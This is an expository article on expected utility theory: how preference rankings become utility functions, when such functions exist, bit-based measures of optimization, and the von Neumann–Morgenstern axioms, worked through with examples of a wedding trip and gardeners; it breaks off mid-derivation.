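# Utility functions in expected utility theory: how preference rankings become numbers, and whether those numbers can measure success

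## Preferences, gambles and the two roles given to utility

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Under expected utility theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which nearly always means a person.

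R. A. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, treats the rule as advice on how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcomes. Classical economists have often used the same mathematics to describe or predict what people actually choose. The rule fails as a description in many real-life situations, but Briggs points out that these failures do not settle whether people ought to follow it.

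### A traveller on the way to a wedding

A traveller is invited to a wedding in a distant city. Her decision has three possible outcomes: she arrives in time for the ceremony and stays for everything after it (A), she arrives in time for the dinner only (B), or she misses the wedding (C). An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. If the traveller also cared whether she arrived with her luggage, "ceremony with luggage" and "ceremony without luggage" would be different outcomes. She does not, so three are enough, and exactly one of them will happen.

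The traveller likes A best, then B, then C, and this ordering is her preference ranking. Rankings can contain ties, so theorists usually start from the relation "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. She strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as good as the other.

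Theorists disagree about what a preference is. According to what economists call revealed preference theory, a preference is only a pattern in what somebody chooses or would choose. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson report in *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most philosophers and decision theorists instead consider a preference to be a judgment that one option is better or more desirable than another, and think this judgment explains the choice. If the traveller's preferences are only patterns in her choices, then the numbers her utility function assigns just summarize those choices and need not correspond to anything in her head. If her preferences are judgments, the numbers describe an attitude of hers, and one can at least ask how strong it is.

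Neither view restricts what people may prefer. Expected utility theory does not assume that people are selfish. Briggs gives the examples of someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, and of a parent who would die to save a child. The traveller may find ceremonies tedious and still rank A first, because the bride is an old friend who would be hurt by the traveller's absence.

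A traveller can get to a wedding by train or by plane. The train is certain to get her there after the ceremony but before the dinner. The plane will get her there in time for the ceremony unless a storm grounds it, in which case she will miss the wedding entirely. The probability of a storm is 0.3, whichever ticket she books.

| | No storm (probability 0.7) | Storm (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
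| Slow train | B: dinner only | B: dinner only |
| Flight | A: ceremony | C: misses the wedding |

The flight is a gamble, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each (much of the literature uses the term "lottery" instead). The flight gives A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. The train can also be treated as a gamble, one that gives B with probability 1. The mathematics works whether the 0.3 is the traveller's own degree of confidence that a storm will come or an objective chance that doesn't depend on what she believes.

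The traveller's ranking of A, B and C does not determine which ticket she should buy. A cautious traveller and a bold one can both put the ceremony first, the dinner second and absence last, and still buy different tickets. For this reason Briggs calls it crucial to the modern approach that people have preferences between uncertain prospects as well as between outcomes. The traveller ranks the train and the flight as well as A, B and C.

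### The numbers

A utility function $u$ reproduces a preference ranking when, for any two options $X$ and $Y$,

$$u(X) \geq u(Y) \quad \text{exactly when the agent finds } X \text{ at least as good as } Y.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the traveller's utilities are $u(A) = 1$, $u(B) = 0.8$ and $u(C) = 0$. The numbers fall in the right order, so they reproduce her ranking of the three outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

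$$EU(\text{option}) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,u(o),$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes $o$, and $P(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent takes the option. For the two tickets this gives

$$EU(\text{train}) = 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8,$$

$$EU(\text{flight}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

Expected utility theory recommends the train, by a margin that depends entirely on the number for dinner. With A at 1 and C at 0, the flight is worth 0.7 regardless of B, so the traveller should take the train if dinner is above 0.7 and the flight if it is below. The ranking "A, then B, then C" doesn't determine that number, which comes from her preferences between gambles through a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

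Expected utility is a forecast. Flying has an expected utility of 0.7 for the traveller, but if she flies, the outcome she experiences will be worth either 1 or 0.

### From pleasure to preference

The word "utility" once meant something else. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined it as the property of an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and held that in his context these all came to the same thing. In a note of 1822 he complained that "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" or "felicity" would. W. S. Jevons carried Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. John Broome recounts in *'Utility'* (1999) that economists then stopped using the word for an object's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good produced, so that a person's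 utility became her own good. The larger change came in the next century, when preference became the central concept of the subject. Ivan Moscati, in *History of Utility Theory* (2022), dates this change to 1900–1950 and the rise of expected utility theory in its modern form to 1945–1955. On the modern reading, saying that A has more utility than B for the traveller means only that she prefers A.

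*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives two standard reasons why economists stopped defining utility as pleasure. One was that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The other was that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings them most of it, so their choices provide all the information. Briggs sets out a further objection from philosophers. Pleasure may not be the only thing worth wanting, and if knowledge, friendship and health also count, there may be no correct rate at which to trade one for another. A utility function that measured good would have to show whether there is more good in the life of an ascetic monk or in that of a happy libertine, while one that measures preference only has to record which life a given person would rather have.

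Kahneman and colleagues reject both of the economists' reasons, and their first example shows how much the old and new meanings of utility can differ. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives a painful shock every time the patient takes out the toast. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal utility in the modern sense, even though their utilities differ a good deal in Bentham's sense. Kahneman and colleagues call the modern quantity decision utility (the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions) and Bentham's quantity experienced utility.

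People without amnesia show this gap too. In a clinical experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 682 patients had a colonoscopy, and doctors left the instrument in a randomly chosen half of them for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came just before. Patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure better than those who did not. Such retrospective ratings depend mostly on the worst and last moments of an episode and very little on its length, and people choosing which episode to repeat generally pick the one they remember as best. A utility function built from these choices can therefore rank a longer ordeal above a shorter one.

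Whether that is a mistake depends on what the patients wanted. Someone who cares about how they will remember an episode makes no error by choosing the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by limiting their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment makes pleasure and pain the relevant standard, and they do not claim that it always is.

Broome thinks that economists never fully separated the two meanings of "utility". In *Lessons from economics*, he says they use the word both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents her preferences. On the second meaning, a person's preferences maximize her utility by definition, because "greater utility" just means "preferred". On the first, that is a substantive claim about people, and quite possibly a false one. The statement that the traveller "maximizes her utility" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker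 makes clear which meaning is intended.

### Target states, success metrics and outside scores

The word "goal" is also used in two ways, which Paul de Font-Reaulx distinguishes in *Two Notions of a Goal*. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to bring about. A success metric is a magnitude that the agent uses to represent whether a state is valuable, and so to register how well it is doing. In de Font-Reaulx's example, eating ice cream is the target state, and the success metric is the value that a biological reward signal conveys when one eats it. The two usually go together, because agents typically come to pursue their target states as a result of optimizing for a success metric. For example, someone tries ice cream, registers it as good, and then starts to seek it out.

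For the traveller on the flight, the target state is to be at the ceremony. If she had taken the train, it would have been to be at the dinner, even though she ranks the ceremony higher, because nothing she did on the train could have got her there sooner. A target state therefore depends on what the agent has set about doing as well as on her preference ranking. The ranking also includes outcomes that nobody aims at, such as C.

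Her success metric is harder to identify. It would be whatever quantity in her goes up when she reaches a pew in time and goes down when the departure board shows a cancellation. It might be a feeling or something she is not aware of. It might also not exist, because a person can rank outcomes and act on that ranking without having any such quantity inside them.

In de Font-Reaulx's essay, "success" means success from the agent's own perspective. De Font-Reaulx clarified this after at least one reader took the term to mean a measure of whether a machine is doing what its designer wanted. The designer's measure is an outside score, a number that an observer uses to judge how well an agent has done. The couple might score their guests by the hours each spent at the wedding, and the traveller's employer, who is paying for her ticket, might score her journey by its price. The traveller need not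 care about or notice either number. An observer may also choose to judge the journey by the traveller's own utilities, scoring it 1 if she reached the ceremony, 0.8 if she reached only the dinner and 0 if she missed both, but using her utilities as the score is still the observer's decision.

### The puzzle

A utility function is constructed to summarize preferences. The traveller already prefers some outcomes and gambles to others, and the theorist finds numbers that reproduce those preferences. But people who use the theory routinely speak of utility as something an agent tries to maximize, which treats it as a success metric. De Font-Reaulx observes that expected utility theory gives utility both roles at once. The function serves as the success metric, while the preferences it summarizes are typically over target states, such as eating the ice cream or being at the ceremony. De Font-Reaulx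 finds nothing formally wrong with this, but holds that it doesn't explain how anyone acquired those preferences.

Students who first meet expected utility theory tend to confuse the two roles, according to Daniel Hausman's chapter *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006). They read the theory as an explanation of why people prefer the gambles they do. On this reading, an agent knows the utility of 100 dollars and the utility of nothing, averages the two, and so arrives at an attitude to a coin toss for 100 dollars. Hausman allows that somebody might use the theory this way as a guide in tricky cases. But expected utilities "only represent preferences; they do not determine them", he writes, and a theorist could not have assigned the numbers unless the agent already had preferences over an infinite set of gambles. The traveller's 0.8 for dinner is one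 of those numbers, so it partly records the fact that she would take the train, even though it is supposed to be her reason for taking it.

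## What a ranking alone can measure

The traveller's utility of 0.8 for the dinner depended on her attitude to the two tickets. Suppose a theorist knows only that the traveller ranks the ceremony first, the dinner second and absence third. The theorist can still write down a utility function, but infinitely many others would represent that ranking equally well.

### Completeness and transitivity

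Economists call a set of comparisons a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options $X$ and $Y$, the agent finds $X$ at least as good as $Y$, or $Y$ at least as good as $X$, or both. It is transitive if, whenever she finds $X$ at least as good as $Y$ and $Y$ at least as good as $Z$, she also finds $X$ at least as good as $Z$.

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) describes a questionnaire that presents every pair of options and allows three answers: I prefer the first, I prefer the second, or I find them equally desirable. Completeness means that the person answers every question, and transitivity limits which answers she can combine. The questionnaire has no box for "much better" or "slightly better", so her answers don't show how strongly she prefers one option to another.

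Slantchev (2012) proves in the lecture notes *Game Theory* that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an agent whose preferences match a set of numbers can compare any two options, which makes her preferences complete. And if $u(X) \geq u(Y)$ and $u(Y) \geq u(Z)$, then $u(X) \geq u(Z)$, so her preferences must be transitive.

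Some sensible ways of forming preferences break one property or the other. A parent who counts one holiday as at least as good as another only when every child agrees will have no view at all when two children disagree, so the parent's preferences are incomplete. Now suppose the traveller compares three hotels by price, distance and comfort, and prefers whichever hotel wins on two of the three:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
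|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Anchor | Bell | Crown |
| Distance | Bell | Crown | Anchor |
| Comfort | Crown | Anchor | Bell |

Suppose a traveler prefers whichever of two hotels is better on at least two of price, comfort and distance. The Anchor beats the Bell on price and comfort, the Bell beats the Crown on price and distance, and the Crown beats the Anchor on distance and comfort. Her preferences form a cycle, so no three numbers can represent them. Ignoring small differences can also cause a problem. If she doesn't care about delays of less than a minute, she is indifferent between arriving at noon and 40 seconds later, and between 40 and 80 seconds later, but she prefers noon to 80 seconds later. If indifference means equal numbers, all three times must get the same number, which contradicts that preference.

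Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions about pairs from nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them gave fully transitive answers. Nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of them. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on a set in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris, at the same price and in the same class of hotel, with the details listed in a different order. Almost all respondents said they were indifferent between these two packages, but the inconsistent ones compared them differently with the third.

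This is good evidence that people answering a long and tiring questionnaire do not have transitive preferences over the options as described. It is weaker evidence against transitivity as a standard because, according to Osborne and Rubinstein, people who learn of such inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and change their answers. But a theorist who wants a utility function for a real person may first have to correct that person's answers, which requires someone to decide which answer was the mistake.

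### Numbers for a finite ranking

When the options are finite in number and the preferences are complete and transitive, finding a utility function takes only counting. Give each option the number of options that it strictly beats:

$$u(X) = \text{the number of options } Y \text{ such that the agent strictly prefers } X \text{ to } Y.$$

These numbers preserve the agent's ranking. If she strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, then by transitivity $X$ beats everything that $Y$ beats. $X$ also beats $Y$, and $Y$ does not beat itself, so $u(X)$ is larger than $u(Y)$ by at least one. If she is indifferent between $X$ and $Y$, they beat exactly the same options and get the same number. For the traveller, the ceremony gets 2, the dinner 1 and absence 0.

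Osborne and Rubinstein reach the same result by assigning 1 to the worst options in the set, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on. They apply this method to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer cares most about sitting far back, and among seats in the same row she prefers the one furthest to the left. If rows are counted from the screen and columns from the left, her utility for the seat in row $r$ and column $c$ is $50r - c + 1$, which runs from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best.

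Neither method has any special authority. Let $f$ be an increasing function, meaning one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. Then $f(u(X)) \geq f(u(Y))$ exactly when $u(X) \geq u(Y)$, so the transformed numbers reproduce the same ranking. Squaring the traveller's counts or taking their square roots changes nothing about which outcome she likes better. It does change what happens when someone averages them:

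| Utilities | Ceremony | Dinner | Absence | Average for train | Average for flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Squares of the counts | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Square roots of the counts | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

The flight scores higher with the counts or their squares, but the train scores slightly higher with the square roots. All three rows rank the outcomes the same way, so that ranking alone doesn't make one row more correct than another.

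Numbers that represent only a ranking form an ordinal scale, meaning that only their order carries information. We can use the order to tell which of two outcomes is higher, or which is the median of several, but not whether the dinner is closer to the ceremony than to absence, because we can stretch either gap without changing the order.

### A ranking with no utility function

Counting runs into difficulty when an option can beat infinitely many others. Osborne and Rubinstein set an exercise about someone who ranks every even positive whole number above every odd one and prefers larger numbers within each group. The number 2 then beats every odd number, so whole-number utilities cannot work, because infinitely many of them would have to fit between $u(1)$ and $u(2)$. Fractions solve the problem if each odd number $n$ gets the utility $1 - 1/n$ and each even number $n$ gets $2 - 1/n$.

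A complete and transitive ranking always has a utility function if the options are countable, meaning that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable. With that many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function.

The standard example uses pairs of real numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, each between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the pair with the larger first number, however small the difference, and looks at the second number only to break a tie. So $(0.3, 0.1)$ beats $(0.2, 0.9)$, which beats $(0.2, 0.8)$. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. It is complete and transitive. The filmgoer's ranking of seats was also lexicographic, but she had only 2,000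 seats to rank.

Suppose that some function $u$ did reproduce the ranking of pairs.

1. For every $x$ between 0 and 1, the agent prefers $(x, 1)$ to $(x, 0)$. So $u(x, 1)$ is greater than $u(x, 0)$, and there is a gap between the two numbers. Call it the interval $I_x$.
2. If $a$ is greater than $b$, the agent prefers $(a, 0)$ to $(b, 1)$. So the bottom of $I_a$ lies above the top of $I_b$, and the two intervals do not overlap.
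3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one from each interval. Because the intervals do not overlap, different values of $x$ get different fractions.
4. There is now a separate fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But the fractions are countable and these real numbers are not, so this is impossible. No such $u$ exists.

Osborne and Rubinstein credit the example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in a footnote in 1954. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticized finance texts for treating completeness and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function, and noted that one can fail to exist even when there is only one good. For example, no utility function represents the ranking that orders the real numbers by their distance from zero and puts the positive number higher when two are equally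 far away. Every positive $x$ would need a gap between $u(-x)$ and $u(x)$, so the same proof applies.

Debreu's theorem gives the condition for a utility function to exist. There must be a countable set of benchmark options, called an order-dense set, such that whenever the agent strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, she finds $X$ at least as good as some benchmark $Z$, and $Z$ at least as good as $Y$. The benchmark may be $X$ or $Y$ itself.

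Given a list of benchmarks $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3, \ldots$, a weighted version of counting produces the utilities:

$$u(X) = \sum_{n} \frac{b_n(X)}{2^n},$$

where $b_n(X)$ is 1 if $X$ beats $Z_n$, ½ if they tie, and 0 if $Z_n$ beats $X$. The shrinking weights keep the total finite even when $X$ beats infinitely many benchmarks. If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, then $X$ does at least as well as $Y$ against every benchmark and strictly better against the one that sits between them, so $u(X)$ is greater than $u(Y)$. The lexicographic ranking has no such list, because it would need a separate benchmark for each $x$, somewhere between $(x, 0)$ and $(x, 1)$.

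Economists often replace order-density with a continuity condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, as Peter Fishburn notes in the survey *Ordinal measurement*. Continuity is easier to picture. Roughly, it requires that if every option in a converging sequence is at least as good as $Y$, then so is the option the sequence converges to. Lexicographic rankings violate this. The pairs $(0.1, 0)$, $(0.01, 0)$, $(0.001, 0)$ and so on all rank above $(0, 1)$, but they converge to $(0, 0)$, which ranks below it.

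This counterexample probably matters little for actual people. Anyone who measures first and second priorities to a fixed number of decimal places has finitely many options to rank, so counting can again assign numbers to them. Slantchev also suspects that few people who profess lexicographic preferences hold them. Someone who means "give me liberty or give me death" literally would have to choose death over the most trivial restriction on liberty. The counterexample is still important for the theory because it shows that treating preferences as numbers is an assumption about the preferences, even when no chance is involved.

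### Turning rank into bits

Most rankings that people care about have utility functions, but these are only ordinal, so they can show whether one result beats another without showing how well an agent has done. One proposal is to measure the size of an achievement by how unlikely it was to happen by luck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible states of the world and some way of weighing those states, which can be as simple as counting them. Find all the states at least as good as the one the agent reached, and work out what share of the total they make up. The smaller the share, the smaller the target the agent hit. With a reference distribution $P$, which gives each state a probability in the absence of the agent's efforts, the score of a state $s$ is

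$$\text{bits}(s) = -\log_2 P(\text{a state at least as good as } s).$$

Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by luck. A result scores one bit if a random outcome would be at least as good half the time, two bits if one time in four, and twenty bits if about one time in a million.

Alex Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) develops the idea under the name "absolute optimization". With eight equally likely states and no ties, the best state scores 3 bits, the next 2, the third about 1.4, and the worst 0. If the states are the results of three coin tosses and more heads are better, three heads still score 3 bits, but two heads score 1 because half of all sequences contain at least two heads. Altair scores a change between states by subtracting the starting state's bits from the final state's, so a move up the ranking scores positive and a move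 down scores negative.

The score uses only the ranking and the reference distribution, so it stays the same under every increasing transformation of the agent's utilities. It seems to provide an amount, although the ranking gives only an order. Altair argues that measuring optimization requires knowing which states are better but not how much better, so the ordering involved is "emphatically not a utility function".

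The ranking also need not belong to anybody. Altair imagines space probes that land all over a cratered planet and roll to the bottom of the craters. If lower counts as better, the probes end up in highly optimized states, although they have no goals. In the terms of the previous section, bits are an outside score, and the observer chooses the ranking. Altair acknowledges that an observer could therefore look at whatever a system did, rank that result highest, and conclude that the system is a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky guards against this by attributing a goal to a system only when doing so shortens the description of what it does. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always lands heads" is already as short as any description of the coin's supposed goal.

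The observer also has to choose the reference distribution. Altair's second example is a rocket that carries samples from the same planet back to Earth. The reference distribution could spread the samples evenly over all the space containing both planets, include only places they could reach with the energy in the fuel, or include only orbits that pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes, the less surprising the landing is and the fewer bits it scores, even though the samples end up in the same place. Altair treats this as a matter of deciding what to measure the result against. But a commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such proposals, argues that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem, because it already determines which results are hard to reach.

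### Scoring a process that goes on over time

Bits describe a single state, but agents usually pass through many. Suppose two gardeners, Ada and Ben, look after identical gardens, and their employer ranks the states of a garden, from best to worst, as flourishing, tidy, overgrown and dead. Ada's garden flourishes in the first summer and is overgrown in the second, while Ben's is tidy in both. An employer who compares the gardens after the first summer will prefer Ada's, and one who compares them after the second will prefer Ben's.

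A ranking of the garden's possible states does not determine when the employer should judge the garden. If the job ends on a fixed date, the employer might as well judge on that date. Without a fixed date, there is no obvious time to judge. The employer could wait until the garden stops changing much, but then someone must decide how little change is little enough.

One could count both summers by averaging them, but this requires numbers that the ranking does not determine. If the four states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ada and Ben tie with an average of 2. If a flourishing garden is worth 10 and the rest stay the same, Ada wins 5.5 to 2. If a tidy garden is worth 2.9 and a flourishing one 3, Ben wins 2.9 to 2.

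Without numbers, the employer can compare gardeners only by the position of states in the ranking, such as the best state the garden reached, the worst, or the median. Each comparison rewards a different way of working. Judging by the best state favours a gardener who aims for one excellent summer and neglects the garden afterwards, while judging by the worst favours one who never takes a risk. The employer could instead require that the garden never get worse from one summer to the next, but that would rule out a gardener who digs up a tidy lawn to plant something better.

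A defender of the ranking can answer that only the final state should count. If the employer still treasures the memory of Ada's first summer, that memory is part of the final state, and a sufficiently detailed ranking will reflect it. This is a fair answer when there is a final state and the ranking covers everything that matters, but it does not help an employer who has ranked only gardens, or one whose garden continues indefinitely.

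Bits can be added. With the four states equally likely in the reference distribution, a flourishing garden scores 2 bits, a tidy one 1, an overgrown one 0.42 and a dead one 0. Over two summers, Ada scores 2.42 bits and Ben scores 2. But an employer who adds bits this way is treating them as amounts of value, which makes one flourishing summer worth exactly two tidy ones. The employer's ranking contained no such judgment.

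In a companion draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair also proposes a version of the score for systems that would move up or down the ranking anyway. This "counterfactual optimization" subtracts what would have happened by default, which helps separate a gardener's work from good weather. It doesn't change the comparison between Ada and Ben, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores. The employer still has to pick the date.

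### Scoring results that depend on chance

Comparing the gardeners' methods is harder when the results depend on chance. Suppose now that there is only one summer. Ada's method produces either a flourishing garden or an overgrown one, each with probability 0.5. Ben's produces a tidy garden with probability 0.99 and a dead one with probability 0.01. Whose method is better?

Let $d_1$ be the gap in utility between a flourishing and a tidy garden, $d_2$ the gap between tidy and overgrown, and $d_3$ the gap between overgrown and dead. Then

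$$EU(\text{Ada}) - EU(\text{Ben}) = 0.5\,d_1 - 0.49\,d_2 + 0.01\,d_3.$$

The ranking guarantees only that all three gaps are positive. Ben's method is better if $d_2$ is large compared with the other two, and Ada's is better if $d_2$ is small.

A ranking is sometimes enough to compare two methods. If Ada were at least as likely as Ben to reach each level of the ranking or a better one, no term in the formula would be negative, and her method would have at least as much expected utility as his under every utility function that reproduced the ranking. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither method dominates the other here, because Ada is more likely to have a flourishing garden (0.5 against 0), while Ben is more likely to have one that is at least tidy (0.99 against 0.5).

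Yudkowsky and Altair both recognize this limit of the bits measure. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that scoring a plan with uncertain results, unlike scoring a result already achieved, takes a utility function and not just a preference ordering. Altair, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, describes a choice much like the one between Ada and Ben and says it can be decided only by settling how much better one state is than another. Altair uses this to distinguish agents, which must choose between gambles, from optimization in general, which covers anything that moves up an ordering. That position is consistent as long as the system is deterministic, as the ones Altair studies are, but few observers know enough about a real garden or gardener to treat it as deterministic.

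The measure can still be extended to actions with uncertain results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define an action's score as the average of the bits of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For Ada and Ben, the scores depend on the reference distribution. An observer who knows nothing about gardens might treat the four states as equally likely, while another might know that 40% of the district's gardens flourish, 10% are tidy, 30% are overgrown and 20% are dead.

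| | Equal probabilities | District probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 2 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Tidy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Overgrown | 0.42 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| **Ada's expected bits** | **1.21** | **0.82** |
| **Ben's expected bits** | **0.99** | **0.99** |

Ada's method scores higher with equal probabilities, but Ben's scores higher with the district's. The employer's ranking and the chances that each method gives are the same in both columns, and only the reference distribution differs. A flourishing garden is common in the district, so producing one is less of an achievement and earns fewer bits. The same change reverses the totals for the two summers described earlier. Ada leads 2.42 to 2 with equal probabilities, but Ben leads 2 to 1.64 with the district's.

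So the spacing between the scores comes from the reference distribution, and we have no reason to expect it to match how much the employer cares about each state. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel make a similar complaint about scoring single results by rank. The second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but a rank-based score treats the two cases alike.

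The traveller's tickets show how much the spacing of bit scores can differ from the spacing of utilities. If her three outcomes are equally likely in the reference distribution, the ceremony scores 1.58 bits and the dinner 0.58. The flight then has 1.11 expected bits and the train 0.58, although she prefers the train. A different reference distribution would make the scores match her preferences. If the ceremony had a probability of 0.125, the dinner 0.064 and absence 0.811, the scores would be 3, 2.4 and 0 bits, which are three times her utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.

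The same method works for any finite ranking. One can reproduce any utilities that put the worst state at 0 by choosing the reference distribution so that the probability of a state at least as good as $s$ is $2^{-u(s)}$. The bits will then equal the utilities. But a theorist has to know the traveller's 0.8 before choosing the distribution that yields it, and that number comes from the traveller's preferences between gambles.

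## How choices between gambles fix a utility scale

The traveller's 0.8 for dinner was only a supposition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, they fix the spacing of her utilities as well as their order. Under these axioms, she ranks gambles by their average utility.

### The four axioms

In the axioms below, $X \succsim Y$ means that the agent finds $X$ at least as good as $Y$, $X \succ Y$ that she strictly prefers $X$, and $X \sim Y$ that she is indifferent. $pX + (1-p)Y$ stands for a gamble that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Y$ otherwise, where $X$ and $Y$ may themselves be gambles. Textbooks vary in how they word the axioms, and the version here is close to Stefánsson's in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

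Completeness and transitivity must now hold for gambles as well as for outcomes:

$$X \succsim Y \ \text{ or } \ Y \succsim X,$$

$$\text{if } X \succsim Y \text{ and } Y \succsim Z, \text{ then } X \succsim Z.$$

Completeness requires a view about every pair of gambles. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one among the Anchor, the Bell and the Crown, which can cost money. A traveller with a room at the Crown would pay a little to move to the Bell, pay again to move to the Anchor, and pay a third time to return to the Crown, leaving her where she began with less money.

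Continuity concerns any three options that the agent ranks strictly:

$$\text{if } X \succ Y \succ Z, \text{ then } Y \sim pX + (1-p)Z \text{ for some } p \text{ strictly between 0 and 1.}$$

This excludes outcomes so bad that no risk of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people think they have such preferences. They say they would accept no risk of death for £10, but Stefánsson points out that they would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, and crossing a street carries a very small risk of death.

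Independence is the axiom that critics attack most. For any $Z$ and any $p$ above 0,

$$X \succsim Y \ \text{ exactly when } \ pX + (1-p)Z \succsim pY + (1-p)Z.$$

If two gambles share a part, that part must not affect which of them the agent prefers. Suppose the traveller prefers the flight to the train, and then learns there is a one in ten chance that the couple will call off the wedding. The news makes both tickets worse, but she should still prefer the flight.

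The theorem also assumes that only overall probabilities matter. Stefánsson lists this as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. A chance to win £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row must be as good as a chance to win £5,000 by drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, because each has a probability of 1/8. Someone who prefers the coin tosses because they enjoy the suspense violates this assumption.

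### From the axioms to the numbers

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome, $b$, and a worst, $w$, possibly with ties. If the agent is indifferent between $b$ and $w$, she is indifferent between all gambles, and every outcome can have the same utility. Otherwise, let $[p]$ be the gamble that gives $b$ with probability $p$ and $w$ with probability $1-p$. The proof matches every gamble to a gamble of this form. Wright (2014) does the same in *Utility Theory*.

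1. A higher chance of the best outcome is better. If $p$ is greater than $q$, the gambles $[p]$ and $[q]$ agree except on a slice of probability of size $p - q$, where $[p]$ gives $b$ and $[q]$ gives $w$. Since $b \succ w$, independence gives $[p] \succ [q]$.
2. Every outcome has a matching gamble. For an outcome $o$ strictly between $b$ and $w$, continuity supplies a $p$ with $o \sim [p]$, and by step 1 only one $p$ will do. Call that probability $u(o)$. Outcomes tied with $b$ get 1, and outcomes tied with $w$ get 0.
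3. The matching gambles can replace the outcomes. Take a gamble $L$ that gives outcomes $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$. Replace $o_1$ with $[u(o_1)]$, then $o_2$ with $[u(o_2)]$, and so on. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement, and by transitivity she is indifferent between $L$ and the final result.
4. The result is a chance of the best outcome. Every branch now ends in $b$ or $w$, and the overall probability of $b$ is $p_1u(o_1) + \cdots + p_nu(o_n)$. That sum is the expected utility of $L$, so $L \sim [EU(L)]$.
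5. The sums rank the gambles. For any two gambles, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $[EU(L)] \succsim [EU(M)]$, which by step 1 happens exactly when $EU(L) \geq EU(M)$.

Conversely, anyone whose preferences follow expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence holds, for example, because the shared part adds the same amount, $(1-p)EU(Z)$, to both sides of the comparison and so cancels.

Now take the wedding. The theorist offers the traveller a choice between dinner for certain (B) and a gamble between the ceremony (A) and missing the wedding (C), and varies the chance of A. When it is 0.9 she takes the gamble, and when it is 0.3 she takes the dinner. At 0.6 she is indifferent. Her utilities are therefore

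$$u(A) = 1, \qquad u(B) = 0.6, \qquad u(C) = 0,$$

and these replace the 0.8 supposed earlier. The flight still scores 0.7, but the train now scores 0.6, so she should fly.

The theorem adds little when there are only these two tickets, because someone who would swap the dinner for a 0.6 chance of the ceremony will obviously swap it for a 0.7 chance. It is more useful for a ticket that mixes all three outcomes. Suppose a night coach gets her to the ceremony with probability 0.5, to the dinner only with probability 0.3, and to neither with probability 0.2. She likes the dinner as much as a 0.6 chance of the ceremony, so the coach is as good as a $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ chance of the ceremony. That is slightly worse than the flight, so the theorist can predict that she will choose the flight without asking her about the coach.

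### Zero and unit

The proof set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, but any other two numbers would have served, provided the best got the larger. Let $v$ be another function whose averages reproduce the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between any outcome $o$ and the gamble $[u(o)]$, so $v$ must give them equal values:

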